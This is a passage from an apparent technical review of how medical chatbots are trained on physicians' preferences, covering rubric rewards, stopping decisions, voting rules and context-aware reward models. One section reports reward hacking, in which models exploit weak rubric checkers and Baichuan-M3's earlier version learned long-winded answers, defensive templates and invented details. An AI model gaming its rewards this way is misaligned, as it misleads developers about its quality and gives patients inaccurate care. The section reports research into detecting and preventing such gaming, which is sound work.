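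To discourage redundant questions, the team reduces the reward for the particular exchange in which one occurs. As in the GRPO method that Murphy and Saenz used, training compares several consultations from the same starting point. If R is the reward for one whole consultation, the signal for exchange j is

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, before any penalties. The factor γ_j is 1 for a good exchange, about 0.9 for a minor fault such as stiff phrasing, and about 0.1 for a serious one such as repeating a question. Suppose a consultation earns 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its good exchanges get a signal of +1, so the model becomes more likely to repeat them. A stiffly phrased exchange gets +0.2, and a repeated question gets −6.2.

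The team compared this with two simpler methods. Rewarding only the consultation as a whole led the model to meet more of the rubric but ask more redundant questions. Adding a single penalty for repetition across the whole conversation fixed the redundancy but made the questioning much less logical. The targeted penalty reduced repetition while keeping the questions coherent. A rule against asking too much can therefore do harm if training doesn't penalize the specific question that broke it.

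*MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards useful questions more directly in psychiatric consultations. The model tracks what the patient has reported, which diagnostic criteria it still has to check and which diagnoses remain possible. It earns credit for a turn that reduces the number of unchecked criteria, and has to try again when it repeats a question. A separate reward depends on the final diagnosis. The model chose the correct category out of four 69.0% of the time in simulated consultations based on 400 patient records, against 60.2% for the best alternative.

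#### Combining models with different habits

The Baichuan-M3 team trained separate teacher models for clinical questioning, health advice and general skills, and then combined them. In the final step, the combined model writes its own replies and is penalised for text to which its teachers assign low probability. This penalty, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, is called mode-seeking because it lets a model adopt one of several behaviours and ignore the rest. The team therefore expects the combined model to follow one teacher where they conflict, instead of averaging them.

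The penalty alone doesn't guarantee a choice. Suppose two teachers judge the same message and their penalties count equally. The model with the lowest total penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\pi_2(y \mid x)}$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the teachers' own probabilities. If one teacher asks a question 90% of the time and the other 10%, the combined model asks exactly half the time, which is the worst case for consistency. The penalty does favour replies that neither teacher rules out. With teachers that ask 99% and 30% of the time, the combined model asks 87% of the time, whereas simple averaging would give 64.5%.

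When the teachers are evenly opposed, the model's choice between their strategies has to depend on the reward. The team includes task rewards in this final step, so the model may well settle on one strategy, but the team reports no test of cases where the teachers conflict.

#### Results on ScanBench

The team built its own benchmark, ScanBench, with 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. A model questions a simulated patient, then selects tests and makes a diagnosis. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 72.1 for tests and 74.4 for diagnosis, ahead of all the other models and the physicians, who each had at least five years of experience at leading Chinese hospitals. For questioning, it led GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model from late 2025, by 12.4 points and the physicians by more than 20.

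This is strong evidence that staged training can make a model ask more of the questions on a list, but weaker evidence that the model takes a better history than a doctor. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 items, and questioning scores depend on how many the model covers. A physician who reaches the right diagnosis with ten well-chosen questions would therefore score badly on questioning. The developers also trained the model to meet similar clinical rubrics. ScanBench scores don't measure whether the model treats the same patient the same way twice.

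### Learning when to stop from diagnostic results

A developer can also settle the factual part of the dispute without asking annotators what they prefer. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) trained a model to recognise when it has enough information by checking whether the information collected so far leads to a correct diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate consultations for 1,233 diagnostic problems. After each question and answer, a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the diagnosis, which gave a success rate for every point in the conversation. They looked for exchanges that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, then replaced each with a less useful exchange, so that the success rate fell below 30%. This produced pairs of nearly identical conversations in which the model should stop in one and continue in the other. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision,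 and they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the conversations, decisions and reasons.

In the woman's case, suppose the model has asked about vomiting and fever and then learns that the pain began near the navel and moved to the lower right. The model should stop asking questions if that answer makes a correct diagnosis likely. If its last question had been about her sleep instead, it should keep asking.

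The matched pairs matter because the model learned the wrong cue for stopping from ordinary examples. Before training, it rarely stopped. After training on the same number of randomly chosen examples, it became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Training on matched pairs made it stop at the points where the success rate jumped. A model that learns from physicians' preferences could also come to rely on conversation length, since longer conversations usually contain more evidence.

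The full method produced more accurate diagnoses than always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to the method's average. The advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training cases did not cover. Further reinforcement learning tended to make conversations longer. The written reasons made stopping decisions steadier over the course of a conversation, but on 102 matched conversations the model made the right decision 66.3% of the time with reasons and 84.9% without them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without reasons had overfitted to conversations of this kind.

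The quality of the labels is limited by the model that makes the diagnoses. A better diagnostician than Llama-3.1-8B might need fewer questions, so "enough information" has to mean enough for the system that will use it. Success rates also give all errors equal weight, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a cold. A developer would need to weight errors by severity before using this method to decide between physicians. If both approaches then proved equally good, the choice would be a matter of style, and a written rule could settle it.

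### How models exploit written rules

A rubric only approximates good care, and a model can learn to satisfy it without improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions while one model checked its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models later judged the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

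The checkers tended to accept partial answers, infer things the model had not said, or give credit for merely mentioning the right topic. A medical chatbot could exploit all three errors. For example, if a criterion requires asking when the pain began and whether it has moved, a weak checker may accept a response that asks only one of these.

A better checker doesn't solve the problem if the rubric omits something important. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the more accurate checker, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics that mainly list things to include, such as a checklist of questions for a patient, will tend to have this effect.

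Dou and colleagues' method was less exposed to gaming, despite its imperfect scorer, because the scorer ranked a fixed set of replies before training began. Training therefore could not steer the chatbot towards new replies that fooled the scorer. Baichuan-M3 was trained directly on its rubric rewards, and its developers admit that the previous version had learned to exploit them with long-winded answers, defensive templates and invented details. They now look for high-scoring answers with hidden faults, use a model to draft new criteria against those faults, and have medical experts approve the criteria. They add a criterion to the rubric only if the model often breaks it, and remove it once the model stops doing so. The fault could presumably return, so retired criteria are worth keeping in the tests.

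Other researchers try to prevent or detect the problem in different ways:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step. It detects exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them.

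### Rules that conflict or have several readings

Written rules can also reproduce the disagreement they were meant to remove. Dou and colleagues' rules require the doctor to verify the patient's condition before diagnosing and to answer the patient's questions. If the woman's first message asks what disease she has, no reply can fully satisfy both rules. Dou and colleagues settle the conflict by weighting goals far above constraints, but many rulebooks don't set priorities.

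Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem, on general chatbots, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving honest business advice, and gave them to twelve leading models. More than 70,000 of the requests produced widely different behaviour. They then had judges check the replies of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. The judges found fault with all five replies in 0.7% of cases where the five models behaved similarly, and in 9.7% of cases where they differed most.

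Some of these failures came from direct contradictions. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. When a request could be either legitimate research or a threat, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. In other cases, very different replies all complied with the rules, which gave no basis for choosing among them. For example, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

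The correlation doesn't prove that faulty rules made the models differ, because hard requests could cause both disagreement and rule-breaking, and the five models also differ in size and training. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. But the examples show that a detailed rulebook can leave a model with no compliant reply, or with several incompatible ones.

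The three judge models that checked replies against the Model Spec also disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measured the same problem with principles derived from preference labels. Two models applying the same principle agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2% of the time, and one model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5% of the time. A developer who replaces 20 physicians with a rulebook and a single judge will therefore still get some arbitrary labels, and changing the judge may change which strategy the labels favour.

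More detailed rules can reduce this variation considerably. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with documents that spell out required elements, exceptions and examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they used the short definitions. The detailed documents cut disagreement between the leading models by a factor of up to 57, to below 3 per 1,000.

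The long documents helped people less than they helped language models. Three annotators using the document on non-violent crime were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep so many rules in mind, so annotators fall back on intuition. The models' agreement may partly reflect shared biases. Sorting harmful content is also a different task from choosing between a question and a diagnosis.

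Their method for improving the rules should still work for medical chatbots. They have models from several companies apply the rules to real conversations, trace each disagreement to the passage in the rules that caused it, and let an AI system draft a correction. After a person approves the change, the models apply the revised rules to the same conversations. A developer of medical chatbots could start with the cases on which physicians' labels conflict most, such as the opening of non-urgent consultations.

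This process makes the rules clearer but not necessarily right, and a clear rule can discourage good practice. In the earlier scoring example, giving a diagnosis and then asking questions scored 2.8, while the reverse order scored 4.6, even though both doctors had the same information and the same diagnosis by the second reply. The gap is too large for the method to discard the pair as a tie, so the chatbot could learn that guessing early was wrong. Yet experienced physicians often form an early hypothesis and test it, and sharing it may reassure a patient or explain why the next question matters.

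Before adopting such a rule, the developer should ask physicians whether they find the losing reply acceptable, and compare how accurate the two approaches are. If both are sound, the rule could give full credit to an early diagnosis when the doctor presents it as provisional and asks a question that could rule it out. The chatbot could then use either approach, and without a further rule about when to use each, it could start switching between them again.

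## Settling on one behaviour when annotators still disagree

Clearer rules can't settle every dispute. If physicians still disagree about a type of case, the developer has to override some of their preferences to make the chatbot handle it the same way every time. The developer can discard or discount the contested pairs, give some physicians' choices more weight than others', or change the rule that combines their choices. These methods differ in whose preferences they override, and some of them can make the chatbot switch between behaviours at random again.

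### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

The simplest approach is to train only on pairs that annotators agree about. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of online posts. They drew four sets of 2,000 pairs from 64,832 existing judgements: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the whole range of agreement, and one chosen at random. They fitted a reward model to each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on the whole range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

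The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the models rewarded. These are the correlations between each model's scores and expert ratings of news summaries:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Whole range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

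Pairs with high annotator agreement tend to contain an obvious fault, so a model trained only on them has little chance to learn finer distinctions. But keeping the harder pairs hurt factual consistency, on which the model trained on the whole range of agreement did much worse than the model trained on high-agreement pairs.

The study is weaker evidence about opposing camps, because Gooding and Mansoor attribute most low agreement to replies of similar quality. In their example, 22 annotators split 11–11 over two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip. Labels on such pairs are nearly random, so a model learns little from them. Two schools of physicians would split just as evenly between a reply that asks a question and one that gives an early diagnosis, but each label would reflect a real preference.

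Dropping those pairs would not make the chatbot neutral. In the earlier audit example, physicians disagreed about 1,500 pairs from the opening of non-urgent consultations. The question wins in only 19% of the 2,500 remaining pairs, compared with 32% of the full set. A reward model that generalised from the remaining pairs could easily learn to diagnose at once in the cases where physicians were divided, in which case the developer would have sided with one school by accident.

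Down-weighting keeps the contested pairs but reduces their influence. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, calculate how much to reduce it. Their conflicts are not between people. Each pair has one preference label and a separate score for something the developer cares about, such as brevity, and a conflict pair is one in which the preferred reply scores worse. In HelpSteer2, the preferred reply was the longer one in 57% of pairs. Training on these pairs makes replies longer (the paper calls this pressure), while training on the others makes them shorter (repair). The ratio of repair to pressure is

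$$\rho = \frac{(1-p_c)\,\bar{g}_{\text{match}}}{p_c\,\bar{g}_{\text{conf}}}$$

where p_c is the share of conflict pairs and the two g terms are the average differences in length among the other pairs and among the conflict pairs. If those differences are equal, the ratio is 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75. The method, conflict-aware DPO, then gives conflict pairs an average weight of 0.75. Mild conflicts keep nearly their full weight and severe ones lose almost all of it. If the ratio is 1 or more, the method leaves the weights alone.

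The actual ratio for HelpSteer2 was 0.71, because the differences in length were slightly larger among conflict pairs. Liu and Yan tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several average weights:

| Average weight of conflict pairs | Change in expected length (characters) | Probability of the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.4% |
| 0 (all dropped) | −46 | 48.9% |
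| 0.3 | −30 | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | −15 | 55.0% |
| 0.7 | −5 | 56.0% |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | +20 | 56.6% |

Length stopped changing at a weight of about 0.76, close to the prediction. On four other datasets where conflicts dominated, the prediction was off by 0.11 to 0.30. Dropping every conflict pair kept only 7% to 41% of ordinary DPO's gain in preference learning on four of the five datasets, and on the fifth the model ended up below its starting point. This comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage, because the researchers measured the gain on the training pairs, including the conflict pairs that the filtered model was not trained on.

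The full method also adjusts training as it goes, pushing the model less on conflict pairs and more on the rest. On HelpSteer2, it raised the probability of the preferred reply to 64.0% and lengthened replies by 19 characters. Liu and Yan compare this with an increase of 59 characters for ordinary DPO, but their table of weights gives only 20 for ordinary DPO, with the same 56.6% probability in both cases. On the three other tasks in the main comparison, the method's increase in the side effect falls between the paper's two figures for ordinary DPO. The two sets of DPO figures probably come from different training set-ups, so it isn't clear how much the full method reduces the side effect.

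The formula would give the wrong result if applied directly to a dispute over strategy. Suppose the developer's written rule favours asking first, but 60% of labels favour the early diagnosis. With equal gaps, the conflict pairs get a weight of 0.67, and 0.67 × 60% is 40%, which equals the share on the other side. The method is designed to produce this tie so that training doesn't shift the criterion. But a tie leaves the model at the reference model's odds, and if those are even, the model mixes the two strategies equally.

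To get steady behaviour, the developer has to favour one side deliberately, and a small change in weighting is enough. In the audit, 52% of labels at the opening of non-urgent consultations favoured asking a question. Giving the other 48% a weight of 0.72 makes the split equivalent to 60–40. By the split-label calculation, with beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the model then asks 98% of the time instead of 69%. This overrides the physicians who prefer an early diagnosis, but the model can still learn from their labels which diagnoses are better than others.

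### Counting skilled clinicians for more

A developer may want a better reason to discount an annotator's labels than which side the annotator took. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting clinicians by their skill at the task. It uses a different kind of label, a clinician's decision to accept or override an AI system's treatment recommendation.

In Singh and colleagues' main example, the system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines support for heart failure. Of 50 clinicians, 35 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they aren't confident about starting the drug themselves. A model that treats these overrides as preferences will learn that the drug was a poor recommendation and stop suggesting it, an effect the researchers call suppression bias. A clinician who accepts 95% of all recommendations causes the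 opposite problem, because those acceptances provide almost no evidence of whether the advice was good.

Their remedy gives each clinician a skill score κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine, and weights labels by β₀ + β₁κ. They don't give values for the constants, though the result depends on them. Suppose the 70% who override are novices with a skill of 0.2, and the 30% who accept are experts with a skill of 1. If each label counts in proportion to its weight, an expert's label must count more than 2.3 times as much as a novice's for the experts to outweigh the majority. This requires β₁ to be more than 2.5 times β₀.

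The greater difficulty is measuring skill. The method alternates between scoring clinicians by how well the current reward model predicts their decisions and refitting the reward model with the new weights. A clinician with an unusual but sound approach would therefore get a low skill score. Suppose 60% of clinicians prefer to ask first, and the method gives them a skill of 1 and the others 0.2. With β₁ at four times β₀, the 60–40 split now counts as 81–19. The method has treated a difference in style as a difference in skill, with no evidence that either group is better at medicine.

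Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and would check the finished model against patient outcomes, rejecting it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. That check could catch a harmful consensus, but if both styles work equally well, it would pass a model that had learned to reject one of them. It also depends on separating the effect of a decision from everything else that happened to the patient. The researchers also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weights amplify it, and that once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept it, so the system gets no new evidence that dropping it was a mistake.

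The proposal grew out of work on one live system, but the paper reports no experiment, and its override rates are only illustrations. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. Until results appear, the distinction is the useful part of the proposal. A developer of a medical chatbot could measure skill separately, by having physicians judge cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and use the weights only where a label can be right or wrong. A physician's skill at recognising appendicitis is a reason to trust their view of which diagnosis is correct, but a much weaker reason to prefer their way of opening a conversation.

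### One set of physicians, four winners

Even if everyone's preferences count equally, the outcome depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose 20 physicians rate three replies to the woman with abdominal pain on a scale from 0 to 10. One reply only asks questions, one only names appendicitis, and one names appendicitis as a possibility and asks a question to test it.

| Physicians | Questions only | Diagnosis and question | Diagnosis only |
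|---|---|---|---|
| 8 who want a full history first | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 who want to test an early guess | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 who want a reply to do one thing | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Four voting rules give four different results:

| Rule | Result | Data it needs | Whom it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Questions only | Each physician's favourite | 12 who prefer the bare diagnosis to questions |
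| Borda count | Diagnosis and question | Pooled comparisons of every pair of replies | 13 who prefer questions only |
| Max-min | Diagnosis only | Known groups, with scores on a common scale | 15 who prefer the diagnosis with a question |
| Maximal lottery | Questions 50%, both 20%, diagnosis 30% | The share preferring each reply in every pair | Anyone who wants the same reply every time |

The rules can diverge this much because the majority preferences form a cycle. Annotators prefer questions to the mixed reply 13–7, the mixed reply to the bare diagnosis 15–5, and the bare diagnosis to questions 12–8. Whichever reply the developer picks, a majority of annotators prefers another.

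### Majority and Borda

Standard RLHF with pooled labels ranks replies by Borda count, so a reply can lose even when more than half of annotators put it first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red has the highest Borda count because it wins seven individual comparisons, five against green and two against blue, while blue wins six and green two.

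They reproduced this in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. The version trained with standard RLHF chose red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, the RLHF version chose blue, although preferences between red and blue had not changed. This demonstrates the theory cleanly, but the model only had to produce one word in response to one prompt.

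Borda's defenders can reply that red is a reasonable choice because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that such compromises can favour bland replies over distinctive ones. Among the 20 physicians, five rate the Borda winner 1 out of 10, so it is not a safe compromise there.

The mixed reply's lead is also small, with an average win rate of 55% against 52.5% for questions and 42.5% for the bare diagnosis. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give each reply, a model tuned on the fitted scores gives the mixed reply 65% of the time, questions 33% and the bare diagnosis 2%. So ordinary training can also produce inconsistent behaviour here. A smaller beta would make the model more consistent but would also amplify any error in the ranking.

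Near-copies of a reply can reverse such a narrow result. If the candidates include a near-copy of the mixed reply, questions beat both versions 13–7. The average win rate of questions rises to 57% and the mixed reply's falls to 53%, so the most popular reply loses because it was duplicated. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prevent this by giving less weight to replies that resemble others in the dataset. In their case study, where language models wrote the answers and acted as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted one's. The developer still has to decide how to measure resemblance. A measure based on wording might separate two questions that serve the same purpose, so for a medical chatbot it may be better to group replies by strategy.

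Real reward models don't follow the Borda ranking exactly either. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a fixed set of features can give the lower score to the reply that every annotator prefers. The model has to fit all comparisons with the same few parameters, and may get a unanimous pair wrong to fit the others better.

A developer could settle each pair by majority vote before training. With the 20 physicians, this produces no overall winner, because each of the three replies wins one vote and loses the other. All three then get equal scores, and the model keeps the reference model's odds among them. Even when the votes don't form a cycle like this, small panels will pick different winners for similar pairs.

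Voting once on each type of case and applying the result to every pair of that type works better. In the audit, this would mean deciding that questions are better than a diagnosis at the start of non-urgent consultations, and reversing the 720 labels that favoured a diagnosis. The labels would then be unanimous, so training would have no split to reproduce. Some of those 720 labels may have been right about a particular patient, so the developer should look for such cases before reversing anything, for example by checking which questions physicians rated unacceptable.

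### Protecting the worst-off group

Even a steady majority can leave a minority with replies it dislikes. Gopinadh and colleagues argue that a training objective is unfair if the way it combines preferences systematically disadvantages any group. Max-min is meant to prevent this by choosing the behaviour that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the idea to language models. They start by sorting annotators into groups, which requires knowing who gave each label. Each group has its own reward model. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits the reward models and repeats until the groups settle. In the second stage, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model, trains the model for that group for one step,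 and checks again. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where r_u is the reward model for group u.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed long. Training with max-min made them both positive and short. One review can satisfy both groups, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than one between annotators who want a chatbot to give a diagnosis immediately and annotators who want it to hold back.

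The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. The figures show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's, judged by each group's tastes:

| Groups | Max-min | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
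| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Max-min improves the minority's results by 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one column, but the middle column is the fairer comparison because the max-min models apparently learned from groups of equal size. There, the advantage averages about three points. Max-min leads in all six cases, but with only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points.

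Max-min also works poorly for the small groups it is supposed to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions of minority annotators and found that the minority needed to be about 20% of annotators before its results came close to the majority's. Below that, it has too few labels to train an accurate reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns the features that all groups share from the whole dataset, and uses each group's labels only to learn that group's weights on those features. This improved win rates by up to 20% over max-min. Physicians who disagree about when to diagnose probably agree on much else, such as avoiding false statements, so sharing data in this way makes sense. *MPO* (2025) argues that max-min is also impractical because competing objectives make training unstable and training several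 reward models takes a lot of compute.

A more basic problem is that max-min compares one group's satisfaction with another's. In the example, the bare diagnosis wins only because the five physicians who want a reply to do one thing give low marks to everything. They never rate a reply above 4, so the rule selects their favourite. If they added four points to every rating, their preferences would be the same, but the chatbot would no longer give a bare diagnosis every time. Max-min would instead choose a random mixture of 20% questions, 40% mixed replies and 40% bare diagnoses, which gives every group an average rating of 6.6.

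Developers can't determine from preference pairs whose judgements to trust. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so which group has the lowest reward may be arbitrary. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can reliably recover the average reward of a population of just two different people, because pooled choices don't show how strongly each person feels. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one provides enough information to pursue egalitarian goals. Otherwise, the developer needs ratings with fixed meanings, such as "unacceptable" or "safe but unhelpful".

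Whether a minority of annotators deserves this protection depends on why the developer consulted them. The case is strongest when they represent the public, under Coyne's distinction between the roles annotators can play. Physicians who label medical conversations are usually consulted for their judgement, and the chatbot must not fail its patients. A max-min rule over groups of patients, such as those with urgent and non-urgent conditions, could therefore be easier to defend than one over schools of thought among physicians.

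### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule that respects majorities but doesn't force a winner when they form a cycle. A maximal lottery assigns each reply a probability so that no other reply, or mixture of replies, would beat it on average. Formally, let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. The lottery p must satisfy

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p(y)\,M(y,y')\,q(y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } q$$

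If one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, as with blue among the five people choosing a colour. In a three-way cycle like the physicians', each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The mixed reply beats the bare diagnosis by 10 votes, so questions get a weight of 10. The mixed reply gets 4 and the bare diagnosis 6, so the probabilities are 50% for questions, 20% for the mixed reply and 30% for the bare diagnosis.

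Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule in language models. It uses a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, rather than one that scores each reply separately. The language model is then trained to write replies that are predicted to be preferred at least as often as replies from versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one such method on Gemma 2 2B. The trained model chose blue almost every time in the first example, whether or not green was an option. They also simulated three people whose preferences form a perfect cycle. The lottery-based model then chose each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with standard RLHF chose green every time, purely because of chance in training.

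There is a strong theoretical argument for the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues measure the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a rule delivers, so a lower ratio is better. If people's choices follow their satisfaction closely, with a precision of η, this ratio is at most about η/2 for a maximal lottery and at least about η for Borda. No rule that receives one anonymous comparison per person can improve on η/2. But the guarantee concerns the average satisfaction of the people who gave the labels, and it does not take consistency into account.

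That omission matters for a medical chatbot. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when there is no consensus, an even mixture reflects people's views better than an arbitrary winner. This is harmless for favourite colours, but with the 20 physicians' preferences, two patients with identical symptoms could get entirely different consultations, so the method itself would cause strategy inconsistency. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning the model in proportion to the population. If the chatbot gave each group's favourite reply in proportion to the group's size, it would vary even when one reply had a clear majority.

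The probabilities can also change a lot when only a few people change their minds. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the rule to rank language models, shows that a slightly different mix of two user groups can change the lottery even if every majority preference stays the same. If one physician moved from testing an early guess to wanting a full history, the mixed reply would fall from 20% to 10% and the bare diagnosis would rise from 30% to 40%. If three moved, questions would have an outright majority and get 100%. A developer who sampled another 20 physicians could easily get a chatbot that behaves differently.

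A developer who likes the rule's fairness can draw the lottery once, before training, and label every pair of that type to match the result. The physicians' preferences then still determine each reply's chance of being chosen, and the model treats every patient the same way. But a cycle in the physicians' preferences is also a sign that they consider none of the replies clearly best. Before leaving the choice to chance, the developer should test which reply leads to the most accurate diagnoses and ask patients which they prefer.

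## Letting the behaviour depend on the user or the situation

Two physicians who label the same pair differently can both be right, because they may have imagined different patients. Suppose a patient writes only "My back hurts". One reply asks how long the pain has lasted, and the other tells the patient to go to an emergency department. A physician who pictures an office worker with years of mild pain will choose the first reply, while one who pictures someone who has just lost bladder control and feeling in the groin will choose the second, because those symptoms suggest a dangerous condition.

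The developer doesn't have to override either physician here. The remedy is to make the missing condition part of the input, so that the model uses each strategy steadily where it fits. In this invented example, half of the physicians imagine each patient, beta is 0.1 and the reference odds are even:

| What the physician and the model know | Labels favouring the question | Model asks |
|---|---|---|
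| Only that the patient's back hurts | 52% | 69% |
| Pain for years, no red flags | 96% | over 99.9% |
| New numbness and loss of bladder control | 8% | under 0.1% |

The physicians nearly agree about each patient, and the near-tie appears only when nobody writes down which patient they mean.

### Writing the condition into the label

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the judgement into two steps, first determining the context and then judging the replies given that context. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 paired examples. Each pair of replies comes with two contexts that reverse the preference, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. Existing models used the added context but sometimes gave it too little weight. A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these examples,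 followed context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. The examples were deliberately easy to judge once the context was known, so real consultations will be harder.

This approach needs no labels from the user if the conversation already contains the condition. The condition can also be a general profile of the user, which Pitis and colleagues could infer well from 16 to 32 of that user's choices. Profiles helped less than descriptions of the specific situation, which is encouraging for medicine, where the situation usually matters more than the patient's tastes.

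The same paper gives a bound that shows where errors come from. Let Δ_c be one reply's true lead over another in the actual context c. A hat marks the model's estimate, and ĉ is the context the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the correct context. The second is the error added by assuming the wrong context. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that the question scores 3 points higher than emergency advice for chronic pain, and that emergency advice scores 4 points higher when there are red flags. If it fails to detect the red flags, the first term is zero but the second is 7, and the model gives the wrong reply with great confidence.

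Context doesn't remove all disagreement. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague requests. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and sometimes they preferred a different model overall. Pitis and colleagues cite typical agreement of about 65%, so even a 10-point gain would leave a quarter of judgements in conflict, though the two figures come from different data. A developer can test how much context would help by taking a sample of the pairs physicians disagreed on, adding the patient's circumstances and asking the same physicians again. Any disagreement that remains has a cause other than the physicians imagining different patients.

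### Reward models that learn about the user

Some conditions lie in the person and not in the situation. One user may always want a short answer and another a detailed one. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a reward model that adapts to such differences. An encoder network reads several of a user's labelled pairs and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. It gives each number a mean and a spread, which lets it express uncertainty about the user. The reward model then scores a reply from the message, the reply and z. For a user with labelled pairs D_u, training maximises

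$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen},z) - r(x,\text{rejected},z)\big)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

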